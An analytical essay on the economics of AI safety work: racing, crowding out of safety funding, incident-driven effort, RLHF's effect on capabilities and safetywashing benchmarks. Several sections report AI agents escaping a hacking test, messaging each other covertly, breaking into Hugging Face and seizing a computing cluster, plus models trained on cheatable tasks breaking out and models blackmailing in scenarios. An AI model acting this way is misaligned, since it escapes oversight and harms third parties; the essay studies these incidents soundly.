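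| The player's choices and the rival's | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once, against a rival who is always safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always unsafe, against a rival who is always safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Both always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always safe, against a rival who is always unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A single unsafe round is enough to beat a rival who always plays safe, and even in the 90% group it carries only a 10% risk of losing everything. The maximum risk matters much more to someone who always plays unsafe. Participants in every group could therefore have had good reason to take some risks.

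After their predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players copied each other. When a player had just chosen safe development and was level with their rival, an unsafe move by the rival raised the odds of the player choosing unsafe development in the next round by about 80–90%. Players whose first choice was unsafe were also more likely to choose unsafe development later.

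The evidence that falling behind makes people less safe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players had chosen safe development, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter in one version of the analysis. That effect was only just statistically significant, and in another version it wasn't significant. After a player had chosen unsafe development against a safe rival, the estimates suggest that being ahead did not make that player safer and may have made them slightly less safe.

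Nobody in the experiment played without a competitor, so it can't show how much less safely people acted because they were racing. Players may also have seemed to copy each other because something in the earlier rounds influenced them both. The risk fell only on the players themselves, so the results don't show how people treat danger to others. The experiment offers modest support for the idea that people respond to unsafe behaviour by acting unsafely themselves, but AI companies may respond differently because they have boards, lawyers and much more time to think.

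### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic changed its safety rules because of its rivals. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company needs as its models become more capable, had included a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026 without that promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

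This is close to what Armstrong's simple model predicts, since a leader in that model can take more precautions without losing its lead only if it is further ahead. The timing also fits, because the lead in AI had been changing every few weeks and Anthropic could have lost its position very quickly by promising to pause.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, argued that stopping alone wouldn't help anyone if other companies carried on. This is a stronger claim than the models support. In Gan's model of three companies, the risk falls by 18 percentage points when one company slows down, partly because that company adds less danger itself. Kaplan's argument is stronger if almost all the danger comes from whichever company is ahead and a rival can take the lead within weeks.

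Anthropic's policy change is good evidence that competition affects what a safety-minded company is willing to promise, but one change can't show how much racing reduces safety spending. Anthropic didn't say how many dollars or chips it would move from safety to capabilities, and it might have weakened the promise for other reasons, such as difficulty deciding which safeguards were adequate.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow frontier development so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several rivals voiced support. They may have a selfish reason to want this, because in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a rule for everyone lets each company be more careful without losing ground. Critics suspect another selfish reason, since government limits could protect the leading companies from newcomers. A rule that bound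 the leaders as tightly as everyone else and penalized violations would be harder to explain as an attempt to keep newcomers out.

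## Do firms cut their own safety work when others pay for it?

If a donor pays for safety work that a company had already planned, a company under pressure from rivals can cancel its own version and spend the money on developing AI faster. The donor's project then gets finished, but AI is no safer than it would have been without the donation.

Suppose each unit of work on a safety method costs $1 million, and S units save a company 20√S million dollars in lawsuits and lost customers. If a donor provides d units for free, the company chooses its own work, s, to maximise

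**20√(s + d) − s**

One more unit is worth 10/√(s + d) million dollars to the company. This value falls to the unit's cost of $1 million when s + d reaches 100, so the company wants 100 units in total, whoever pays for them. Without a donor, it produces all 100. If a donor gives it 30, it produces 70, and the total stays at 100. But if the company has no use for the method and would never have worked on it, the donor's 30 units increase the total by 30.

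In the first case, the company also has $30 million left over. On the earlier estimates, spending that on extra research computing would bring AI forward by two to seven hours. The real effect is probably much smaller, because a developer that already has more cash than it can turn into chips gains little from saving more.

### When several companies share a method

The theory behind this example comes from research on private giving. Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good*, showed that moving money between people who all contribute to a public good doesn't change the total they provide. Each contributor divides a budget yᵢ between the public good and other spending, cᵢ. At fixed prices, the amount of other spending they choose depends only on the total amount of the public good, G. If one unit of the public good costs $1, adding up everyone's budgets gives

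**total budgets − G = c₁(G) + c₂(G) + …**

This equation contains only the sum of the budgets, so G stays the same however the money is divided among the contributors. If $3 million moves from one contributor to another, the first gives $3 million less and the second gives $3 million more.

In the invented example below, two developers pay for a safety method that they both use. Each wants its other spending to be twice the total spent on the method.

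| | Developer A's budget | A's safety spending | Developer B's budget | B's safety spending | Total for the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $55 million | $15 million | $45 million | $5 million | $20 million |
| $3 million moves from A to B | $52 million | $12 million | $48 million | $8 million | $20 million |
| $10 million moves from B to A | $65 million | $21.7 million | $35 million | Nothing | $21.7 million |
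| A donor adds $10 million | $55 million | $11 million | $45 million | $1 million | $22 million |

*On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) found that a large transfer can change the total because it changes who contributes. The third row fits this result, since B stops paying altogether and can't cut its spending any further to offset what A adds.

In the last row, the one that matters to a donor, the developers cut their own spending from $20 million to $12 million, so a $10 million grant adds only $2 million of safety work. *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, a review of this research by Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), explains that Warr's result covers only money that moves among existing contributors. An outside donor makes the developers richer, and they spend a little of the gain on safety. A company that can easily raise money for anything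 profitable behaves more like the one in the first example and leaves the total unchanged.

Warr also notes that his result doesn't extend directly to several public goods. Cornes and Itaya (2004), in *Models with Two or More Public Goods*, find that when there are several, voluntary giving typically provides too little of them and in the wrong mix. Even if companies would cut their own spending by a dollar for every dollar a donor gives to their favourite safety method, the donor could still improve the mix by funding a method they all neglect.

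### How much do people really cut back?

Andreoni (1993), in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, tested the theory with 108 students in groups of three. Each student had seven tokens to keep or put into a shared fund, with payoffs set so that self-interested players would each contribute three. In some sessions, a "tax" put two of each player's tokens into the fund automatically. If crowding out were complete, players would have voluntarily contributed two fewer tokens. They contributed about 1.4 fewer, so 71.5% of the tax replaced voluntary giving. In the last round with each set of partners, the figure rose to 84%.

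Andreoni cites studies of real donations that found much less crowding out. Government grants displaced 5% to 28% of private giving to charities, and about 13% of individual gifts to public radio. Andreoni suggests that people get some private benefit from giving itself, so a tax is a poor substitute for a gift of their own.

Companies don't give for pleasure, but they benefit from having their own safety teams. An in-house team helps a company understand its models, attract recruits and reassure customers more than a paper published by outsiders does. Crowding out is therefore probably incomplete in AI too, though the percentages from studies of students and radio listeners don't transfer to AI companies.

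Companies also rarely know exactly what others are spending on safety. Barbieri and Malueg show that when contributors have private information, each outside dollar can reduce their total contributions by less than a dollar, exactly a dollar, or more than a dollar. In the last case, outside money would leave less safety work than before.

### Partial substitutes and cheaper methods

Often only part of the outside work replaces work a company would have done. For example, a donor might pay for a test of a model's hacking ability, and half of the test might cover attacks on the company's own customers. The company would have tested for those attacks anyway, so it can cut its own testing by half a unit for each unit the donor provides.

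| Units the company wants | How far outside work replaces its own | Its own work after a gift of 30 | Total | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Fully | 70 | 100 | 0 |
| 100 | By half | 85 | 115 | 15 |
| 20 | Fully | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| None | Nothing to replace | 0 | 30 | 30 |

In the second row, the company's own customers are exactly as safe as before. The whole gain comes from the half of the test that covers attacks on other people, so its value depends on how much those attacks would have harmed them.

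Outside research can also lead companies to spend more on safety. In the earlier fraud-detection example, none of the five developers would pay $50 million for a method that saved it only $20 million. Suppose a donor pays the $50 million and publishes the method, and each developer then spends $5 million to install it. The grant produces $75 million of safety work, an additionality of 1.5. Public funding of ordinary research can increase private spending in the same way.

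Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that testing by American and British government teams "materially improved the security of our systems". This outside work seems to have added to the company's own, though Anthropic might otherwise have paid private testers to find some of the same weaknesses.

### Is commercial safety work worth funding at all?

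In September 2026, a writer who supports AI safety applied this reasoning to safety funding as a whole. The writer expects a company to fund safety until another dollar spent on it earns no more than another dollar spent on capabilities research. Donors who fund commercially motivated safety work, and researchers who take jobs doing it, would then have almost no counterfactual effect. The argument mostly doesn't apply to work on tail risks, because companies have little reason to do it. The writer doesn't think donors have wasted much money this way so far, but expects the problem to grow as companies find more commercial reasons to prevent dangerous behaviour.

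The reasoning is sound if companies know what safety work is worth to them and do it promptly. OpenAI's recent history suggests they may not. In July 2026, its agents escaped from a test of their hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI already had software that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but hadn't used it on these tests. OpenAI estimates in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the version it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

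OpenAI then had to investigate the attack, pause some training and delay its research. This almost certainly cost more than running the monitors would have. One accident doesn't prove that a safety budget was too small, since a sensible company can be unlucky. But OpenAI had been getting warnings since late May, so bad luck is only part of the explanation.

So the claim of zero effect is more accurate about whether companies do commercially useful safety work than about when they do it. OpenAI would surely have started monitoring these tests eventually, but someone who had persuaded it to start in June might have prevented the attack, and could fairly claim credit for the weeks gained.

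### Do incidents set the level of safety?

The same writer also claims that safety effort works like a thermostat. Visible incidents make companies, governments and the public more aware of danger, and companies respond with more safety work. Incidents then become rarer, people worry less, and effort falls again. Effort settles at a level that seems adequate but may be well below what it should be. Preventing small incidents might therefore change little in the long run, even if nobody else would have prevented them.

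Suppose a company does 100 units of safety work a year and has two serious incidents, which it tolerates. A donor starts providing 30 more units each year, and incidents fall to about 1.5. Because this is fewer than the company tolerates, its managers cut its own safety work each year by half of the total still above 100 units. The donor's money then adds 30 units in the first year, 15 in the second and 7.5 in the third. After two years, the donor has paid for 60 units and added 45, an additionality of 75%. After ten years, the donor has paid for 300 units and added about 60, or 20%.

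The long run may therefore matter less than it seems. Someone who expects AI to surpass human scientists within two years should care mostly about the first two rounds of this adjustment, when most of the money still adds to safety. The writer also limits the claim to the period before AI systems could take over the world, because after that, the first visible sign of a failure might be the takeover itself.

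The months before the Hugging Face attack are a good test of the thermostat. The table combines OpenAI's account with Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left messages for each other and reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed, but the runs continued |
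| 27 June | Used their message board to move through OpenAI's network | Staff investigated an alert and decided not to stop the test |
| 4–8 July | Overloaded the software service that held the message board | Rebuilt the service and resumed testing |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Didn't yet know |
| 19–20 July | Took control of an OpenAI computing cluster | Began stopping the tests and traced the attack to its own agents |

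OpenAI's response after 20 July was much larger. It paused training on its latest models intended for release, kept its biggest planned training run on hold, and moved staff to security, safety and alignment. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm, they now have to pause the activity. OpenAI was also preparing for Astra, a more capable model, so the attack doesn't explain every change.

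The small warnings hardly raised OpenAI's safety effort, while the public disaster raised it a great deal. This supports the idea that incidents drive safety work, but it weakens the case against preventing small ones. If a company barely reacts to a minor incident, it won't cut its safety effort much when someone prevents one. The thermostat argument applies mainly to incidents large enough to make the news.

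### Effort at other companies

OpenAI's disclosure also prompted safety work elsewhere. According to a letter to Anthropic from the office of US Rep. Casar, Anthropic's earliest breach of a real computer system occurred in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and reported three breaches a week later.

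Anthropic then paused outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking ability. For several weeks, it also paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and earning rewards. It used the time to build software that blocks a model's attempts to escape from a test. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August.

Anthropic's largest known transfer of staff came earlier, in a company-wide effort that began in early April. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also switched from training models to working on safeguards, and product teams stopped work on most new features. Anthropic had realised that its newest model would attract well-resourced attackers and that its use of AI agents had outgrown its controls.

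Those moves can't have been a response to the July disclosures, so companies don't always wait for a public incident. They fit the first claim, because protecting a valuable model from thieves is safety work that had a commercial motive and needed no donor. But they didn't cover the tests that other organisations ran for Anthropic, where the breaches took place. An outsider who had checked those tests in April would have done work that Anthropic wanted but had overlooked.

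Customers also reacted. Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that several banks limited what their AI agents could reach and how long they could run. One source thought the attack had made banks slower to adopt the latest models. State attorneys general also began investigating OpenAI. If companies expect an incident to bring lost sales and legal trouble, they have more reason to pay for safety themselves, and a donor's money for the same work adds less than it did before July.

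There is less evidence that effort falls when incidents stop. Most of Anthropic's teams had met their targets by early summer and could return to their previous work. That looks a little as if effort eased once the targets were met, but the tighter access rules and better-isolated computers remained. A company can cut a safety budget quickly, but it has little reason to remove a safeguard that already works.

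Safety work paid for by others can also reveal more incidents, which could give firms less reason to cut their own. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that leading AI companies were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) includes only a few such cases, several of which came to light months later because somebody went back and looked. A grant for finding and publishing such cases could therefore make companies more worried.

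### People, harm and the wrong lesson

Even if firms fully offset outside safety work by cutting their own, preventing an incident would still protect the people it would have harmed. OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code collections, according to Axios. A worse incident could kill people. A donor who counts only the long-run level of safety effort ignores the value of preventing such losses.

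The thermostat argument also depends on every unit of safety work being equally good, but the people doing it can differ a great deal. The staff who investigated OpenAI's alert on 27 June decided that the test could continue. At Anthropic, human reviewers dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. More cautious people in the same jobs might have decided differently, at no extra cost to either company. The writer accepts this point, and thinks it matters that safety teams include people who care about catastrophes and won't simply make problems harder to see.

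Companies may also respond too narrowly to an incident. Anthropic has since acknowledged that its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It added tests that target the behaviour directly, including a hacking exercise that a model can't solve without breaking the rules. These tests are sensible, but a future model could pass them and still fail in a way nobody has seen yet.

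Anthropic also looked for a deeper cause. It deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating, and in simulations that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. None of the company's public models behaved as badly in the same simulations. This suggests that removing such tasks from training makes models safer in general, though Anthropic doesn't think cheating is the only cause. Companies also learn little from an incident like this about a model that behaves well until it is powerful enough that it no longer needs to, because such a model would cause no small incidents beforehand.

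### Paying for advocacy instead

The writer who makes both claims would rather see donors fund policy advocacy on catastrophic risks, or ways to check that countries are complying with an AI treaty, and thinks both get far less funding than technical safety research. A large incident might make governments willing to act, and advocates who already had a workable plan could then have a lot of influence. The writer suspects the world would be better prepared for pandemics today if a well-funded lobby had pushed for preparation before Covid-19.

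A law can also prevent crowding out by setting a minimum, which a grant can't do. In the first example, the company wanted 100 units of safety work, so a gift of 30 left the total at 100. If a law required 130 units, the company couldn't stop at 100, and it couldn't cut back after a year with few incidents. This works only if inspectors can tell real safety work from relabelled product work.

Technology companies can also offset advocacy by lobbying against it. The writer acknowledges this but replies that the companies would at least have to spend money, probably much more than the advocates, because the public distrusts technology companies and the advocates have the truth on their side. Extra lobbying should also have diminishing returns, so companies might not be able to offset a large campaign completely.

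The point about cost is weak, because if a $10 million campaign provoked $50 million of lobbying, that $50 million would be about 0.04% of the cash and short-term investments that Anthropic alone held in June. Truth helps advocates only if they are right about the particular law they want, and a badly designed law could do harm. Diminishing returns are a better reason to expect some effect. Some companies may not be opponents. Anthropic has publicly called for a lawful and verifiable way to slow AI development across the industry, though a company can support that in general and still fight a specific bill.

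Suppose the $10 million campaign would raise the chance of a law by one percentage point if nobody opposed it, and the law would make companies do an extra $1 billion of tail-risk work a year for five years. The campaign would then produce an expected $50 million of safety work, or $25 million if lobbying cancelled half of the effect. Paying for $10 million of tail-risk research directly would be better only if lobbying cancelled more than 80% of the effect. But nobody has measured how much the campaign would raise the chance of a law, and if the increase were only a tenth of a point, the campaign would produce $5 million of safety work even without opposition.

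## Does safety research also speed up capabilities?

A donor who funds technical safety research may also speed up AI development, because an AI system is worth more when it does what its users want. Suppose a model writes good software but often ignores instructions and deletes files that its user wanted to keep. Training it to follow instructions makes it safer, but also easier to sell, even though the model hasn't learned to do anything new. The extra revenue can then pay for a bigger model. Some safety research also requires new abilities. For example, an AI system that works out people's values from their behaviour has to understand people well, which is an ability advertisers would pay for.

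### Training on human feedback

The most disputed example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which helped turn language models into chatbots. A language model first learns to predict text, so it may respond to a question with a list of similar questions. RLHF changes its behaviour in three steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same request, and people choose the ones they prefer.
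2. Engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices.
3. The first model writes many more answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Recognising a good answer is much easier than writing a rule for producing one. The reward model also lets engineers do a lot of training with a limited number of human judgements.

RLHF for language models began largely as alignment research. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defends his work on it at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He expected simple versions to run into problems because people can't always tell whether an action will turn out well. But most researchers he spoke to thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in RLHF's deeper problems. He wanted to show that RLHF worked so that others would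 start on those problems.

OpenAI's safety researchers finished their first RLHF project with language models in 2019. They then refined the method until it seemed ready for products, and some of them began applying it. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which used RLHF, in November 2022. According to one estimate, it had 100 million monthly users two months later.

### A few days or a few months?

Christiano argues that researchers can learn how a method fails only after somebody has built it. More ambitious proposals also use parts of such methods. In one, called debate, AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge an answer.

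He thinks the harm was small because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well as RLHF. He also expects slower progress at first to lead to faster progress later, once companies discover how capable their models already are. In a footnote added later, he guesses his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is just over four days.

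Christiano thought that releasing ChatGPT might have brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks. A critic in the replies to his post thought 8–16 weeks was more likely, because the money ChatGPT attracted went more directly into building general AI and because Google and Microsoft had started racing. The critic guessed that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to AI investment, a 2–5% increase by the critic's figures for total investment in 2023, and credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact.

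They also disagreed about whether ChatGPT needed RLHF. Christiano thought ChatGPT had succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and people hadn't realised how good language models had become. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically in early 2023. Microsoft had apparently trained it without RLHF, though this was an outsider's guess. Another commenter thought Microsoft had just trained it badly. A third suggestion was that RLHF improves good answers only modestly but does more to prevent bad ones. That seems plausible, and it would make RLHF commercially important, because a large company is unlikely to release a chatbot that insults its customers.

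Still, 16 weeks is hard to believe. OpenAI released GPT-4 about 15 weeks after ChatGPT, and Christiano expected that people would have noticed the progress by then at the latest. If so, the investment boom would have started at most 15 weeks later, and companies would have made up some of the lost time because chips and research kept improving. The estimate is easier to defend if GPT-4 would also have impressed people much less without RLHF.

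The benefits may also have been smaller than Christiano hoped. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working on one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but he was off by about two orders of magnitude. He finds this the most compelling argument against the value of his work, because safety researchers could have studied other things until somebody else developed RLHF. He thinks the best argument that the work did harm is that safety-minded people helped train large language models at all, rather than anything about RLHF itself.

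Later discussions have focused more on people than on methods. One side argues that few researchers took very advanced AI seriously in the 2010s, so safety researchers made up a large share of those who did and helped found OpenAI and Anthropic. Now that every major developer takes it seriously, this side says, one more safety researcher should speed up capabilities much less. The other side replies that people who think carefully about future AI still give developers a plan to follow, and that groups testing AI models may speed up progress too. The first argument seems stronger for an ordinary new safety researcher, because developers already employ thousands of people looking for improvements.

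### Do safety tests measure safety?

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines whether popular safety tests measure anything beyond general capability. If they don't, a company can train a bigger model, get a higher score and present it as progress on safety, which is the "safetywashing" of the title.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the weighted combination of scores that best separated the models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation in the scores, and they used its value for each model as that model's capabilities score.

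Finally, they used a Spearman correlation to compare the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety test. The correlation is 100% if the two rankings are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low.

| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
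|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long passages | 89% |
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | It gives the kind of answers people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33% |
| Human Jailbreaks | It resists tricks that people use to get harmful answers | −31% |
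| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Scores on about half of the safety tests were closely correlated with capability. How researchers score a test can matter as much as its subject. The Brier score, which measures how well a model's confidence matches whether its answers are right, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. Another measure of confidence, which doesn't reward a model for being right more often, had a correlation of only 20.1%.

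A high correlation suggests that the score will rise as companies build bigger models, so a donor who pays to raise it may achieve little that wouldn't have happened anyway. A strongly negative correlation suggests that the problem will get worse without work aimed at it. But neither figure shows how much safety research speeds up capabilities, because the study compared finished models, not the effects of research projects. QuALITY is also a weak example of a safety test, because researchers use it to try out ways of supervising AI on hard questions, and a model's own score doesn't show whether the supervision works.

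Newer studies support the warning but make it harder to classify whole research fields as safety or capability. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four safety tests on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one test, R-Judge, a model reads records of what AI agents did and decides which are unsafe. The main R-Judge score had a 76% correlation with scores on a general knowledge test, but the share of harmless records a model correctly identified had only a 16% correlation with them. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models on the main score.

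Wang and colleagues' 16% figure was 85% when they had tested only nine models, which shows how misleading a small sample can be. In a separate set of fictional scenarios, more capable models were more likely to blackmail someone or leak information.

*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents are inclined to use dangerous capabilities, found almost no correlation (about 10%) between this inclination and general capability. It measured capability with LMArena, where the public votes on which model gives better answers. Ren and colleagues had used an earlier version of the same vote to measure alignment. Both uses are reasonable because people vote for clever answers as well as answers that do what they asked.

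*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 tests and found that capability tests of the same concept ranked models similarly, but safety tests of the same concept did not. That may be because safety concepts have many parts, not because the tests are bad. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) found that in small models, the overlap between safety and capability depends heavily on how each set of tests is designed. A donor should therefore ask for results on the particular problem a project is meant to solve, ideally from the same model with and without the new method, so that improvements from a better model aren't credited to the method.

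### When is the speed-up worth it?

A project that makes AI safer and also brings it forward is worth funding, as far as catastrophe is concerned, if

**hazard removed > months brought forward × value of a month**

In the main scenario of Gan's race model, where racing carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, a month of delay lowers cumulative hazard by 8.3%, or 0.083. That value is specific to the scenario and is not a real-world estimate.

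Suppose a new way of training models on feedback removes 0.03 of hazard but brings AI forward by a week, or 0.23 months. The lost week adds 0.23 × 0.083 = 0.019 of hazard, so the method still removes 0.011 overall and lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to about 74.7%. If it removed only 0.01 before counting the lost week, it would raise the risk overall.

| AI arrives sooner by | Hazard to remove if racing carries a 75% risk | Hazard to remove if racing carries a 25% risk | Share of all hazard |
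|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.6% |
| 1 week | 0.019 | 0.004 | 1.4% |
| 4 weeks | 0.076 | 0.016 | 5.5% |
| 16 weeks | 0.31 | 0.06 | 22% |

In the safer scenario, a month is worth only 1.7%, but there is also less hazard to remove. The required share is therefore almost the same in both scenarios, at about 6% of all the hazard for each month that AI arrives sooner. This similarity partly reflects how Gan set up the scenarios, so it may not hold in others.

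In Gan's model, safety research can also speed up AI without producing anything a company can sell. When safety research becomes more productive, each month of delay at racing speed removes slightly less hazard, so companies have less reason to hold back. If safety research became 25% more productive and companies kept the same speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But companies would raise the share of their computing power they devote to capabilities research from 50% to 61%, and the risk would fall only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tests, faster racing cancels 26–34% of the reduction in risk. If faster racing cancelled 30% of the benefit in the feedback example, the project would remove 0.021 of hazard, slightly more than the 0.019 that the lost week adds.

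Both sides of the rule are hard to estimate. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) points out that nobody has measured how much hazard safety research removes. The rule also leaves out the benefits of having AI sooner, so it is too strict for someone who expects AI to save many lives.

The estimate of a month's value also applies to a period when AI can already automate machine learning engineering, so it may greatly overstate the harm of speeding up AI by a week in 2018. Christiano expects most useful safety work to happen once researchers have models close to being dangerous. If everything happens a week sooner, they might still have as much time with those models and lose only a week from the early years, when few people worked on safety. But if safety research depends more on slow changes outside AI, such as training new researchers or passing laws, the lost week could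 matter much more.

### Would companies have found it anyway?

Defenders of RLHF often say that companies would have developed it themselves because it was so useful. Christiano thinks ChatGPT's developers, for example, would have tried RLHF or something equally good anyway. A critic replied to his post that if this is true, his work had no net effect, and if it is false, the work did harm by speeding up capabilities.

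The objection is right that the defence reduces the credit as well as the blame. In the feedback example, suppose there is a 90% chance that a company would have developed the same method at the same time. The expected benefit then falls from 0.03 to 0.003 and the expected harm from 0.019 to 0.0019, so the project is still worth doing but achieves only a tenth as much.

But the critic's two options leave out timing and the difference between commercial and safety effects. Christiano replied that it matters whether something is done sooner or differently, and that any harm has to be compared with the benefits. A company that develops RLHF to sell a chatbot may never study how the method fails. Suppose companies would have produced 90% of the commercial effect anyway but only half of the safety benefit. The project then adds 0.015 of benefit and 0.0019 of harm, which is a better result than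 if nobody else would have developed the method.

This is most likely when outside researchers publish failures and tests that companies would have kept private, and less likely when their work mostly improves a product.

### Can safer systems lead to more danger?

One forum post argues that safety research can increase the danger from AI by making companies more willing to release their systems. Without that research, the argument goes, companies would hold back dangerous systems because customers won't buy a cleaning robot that occasionally kills babies, and even reckless developers don't want to die.

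Suppose a developer will release a system if the chance of catastrophe is below 10%, because it bears only part of the harm, while society would accept at most 1%. At 15%, the developer holds the system back. If safety research lowers the chance to 8%, the developer releases it, and the danger rises from zero to 8%. If the developer would have released the system even at 15%, the same research cuts the danger almost in half.

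The argument therefore holds only if the developer can judge the risk and would hold the system back for a long time. Recent history gives little reason to expect this. OpenAI's staff let a hacking test continue after a warning in June 2026, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Even if one developer did hold back, a rival might release something similar within months.

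The post's concern is more convincing when research fixes only the failures that people can see. Suppose an AI agent often makes small mistakes, so banks avoid it, and it also has a rare fault that could cause a disaster. If researchers fix only the small mistakes, many more banks will use the agent and the rare fault will have more chances to do damage. According to the post, this danger is likely to be greatest if AI becomes safe only once researchers have solved the whole problem. Partial progress is much more useful if every advance makes a disaster somewhat less likely. The warning applies mainly to commercially motivated safety work, which donors have less reason to fund in any case.

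Another forum post argues that new safety methods help reckless companies win, because adopting the methods slows careful companies down and lets those that ignore them take the lead. The leader's better models then attract investment and help it do research, so its lead grows.

The author thinks the weakest part of the argument is the claim that careful companies are slower. RLHF is a good counterexample, because it made models easier to sell and any developer could profit from adopting it. The claim that a lead grows also has little support so far, since the lead in AI still changes every few weeks. That could change if AI starts doing most of the research.

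A safeguard that slows down a careful company can still reduce the overall risk of catastrophe if the slowdown is small enough. In a hypothetical race, a careful company and a reckless one each have a 50% chance of building superintelligence first. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if the careful company wins and 20% if the reckless one does, so the overall risk is 15%. A new safeguard lowers the careful company's risk to 6% but also slows it down. The overall risk drops to 14.4% if the careful company's chance of winning falls to 40%, but rises to 15.8% if that chance falls to 30%. The safeguard raises the overall risk only if it reduces the careful company's chance of winning to below about 36%.

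A careful company can also refuse a safeguard that would make it lose the lead. The research behind the safeguard would then be wasted unless a law made every company adopt it, but it wouldn't have helped a reckless company win.

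## How much risk does an extra dollar of safety research remove?

Economists have standard ways to value the harm from a catastrophe, at least for people alive today. Estimating how much a safety grant lowers the chance of one is much harder.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) concludes that in most of the cases he considers, it can make sense to spend at least 1% of GDP a year on making AI less likely to kill everyone, even for people who give no weight to future generations. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, puts that at more than $310 billion a year for the United States.

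### Giving up consumption for safety

American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's GDP per person of about $85,000. Jones also points to Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit a disease that killed about 0.3% of people, though he accepts that 4% may not have been the right amount.

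In his model, each person divides an income between consumption, c, and mitigation, x, to maximise

**u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V**

Here u(c) is the wellbeing from consumption now, δ(x) is the chance of extinction at the end of the period, V is the value of living beyond it, and β discounts that value because it comes later. People should keep moving money into mitigation until

**u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V**

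The left side is the wellbeing a person loses by consuming one dollar less. The right side is the fall in risk which that dollar buys, multiplied by the value of surviving. If s is the share of income that goes to mitigation, the same condition becomes

**s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life**

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones thinks it is plausibly at least 0.01, so that 1% more spending would lower a 1% risk to 0.9999%. He values a life at $10 million, or about 180 times a year's consumption of $56,000. Multiplying the effectiveness, the risk and this ratio gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8% of GDP.

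The full model also specifies how the risk falls as spending grows. In the baseline, the risk is 1% without any mitigation, and unlimited spending could remove half of it. Spending a year's GDP would achieve half of that reduction, lowering the risk to 0.75%. The danger arrives after ten years. With these numbers, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year.

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random, such as a risk between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It averaged 18.4% when he gave some weight to one future generation, and 20.7% when he allowed a risk of up to 10%.

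In a third of the main simulations, the best amount to spend was zero. This happens when the risk is very small or when money does little to reduce it. Jones's approximate test multiplies three numbers: the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, the number of years of spending, and the value of removing all of that risk, in years of GDP. If the product is below 1, society should spend nothing. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the product would be 0.3.

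### Ten years of costs, counted once

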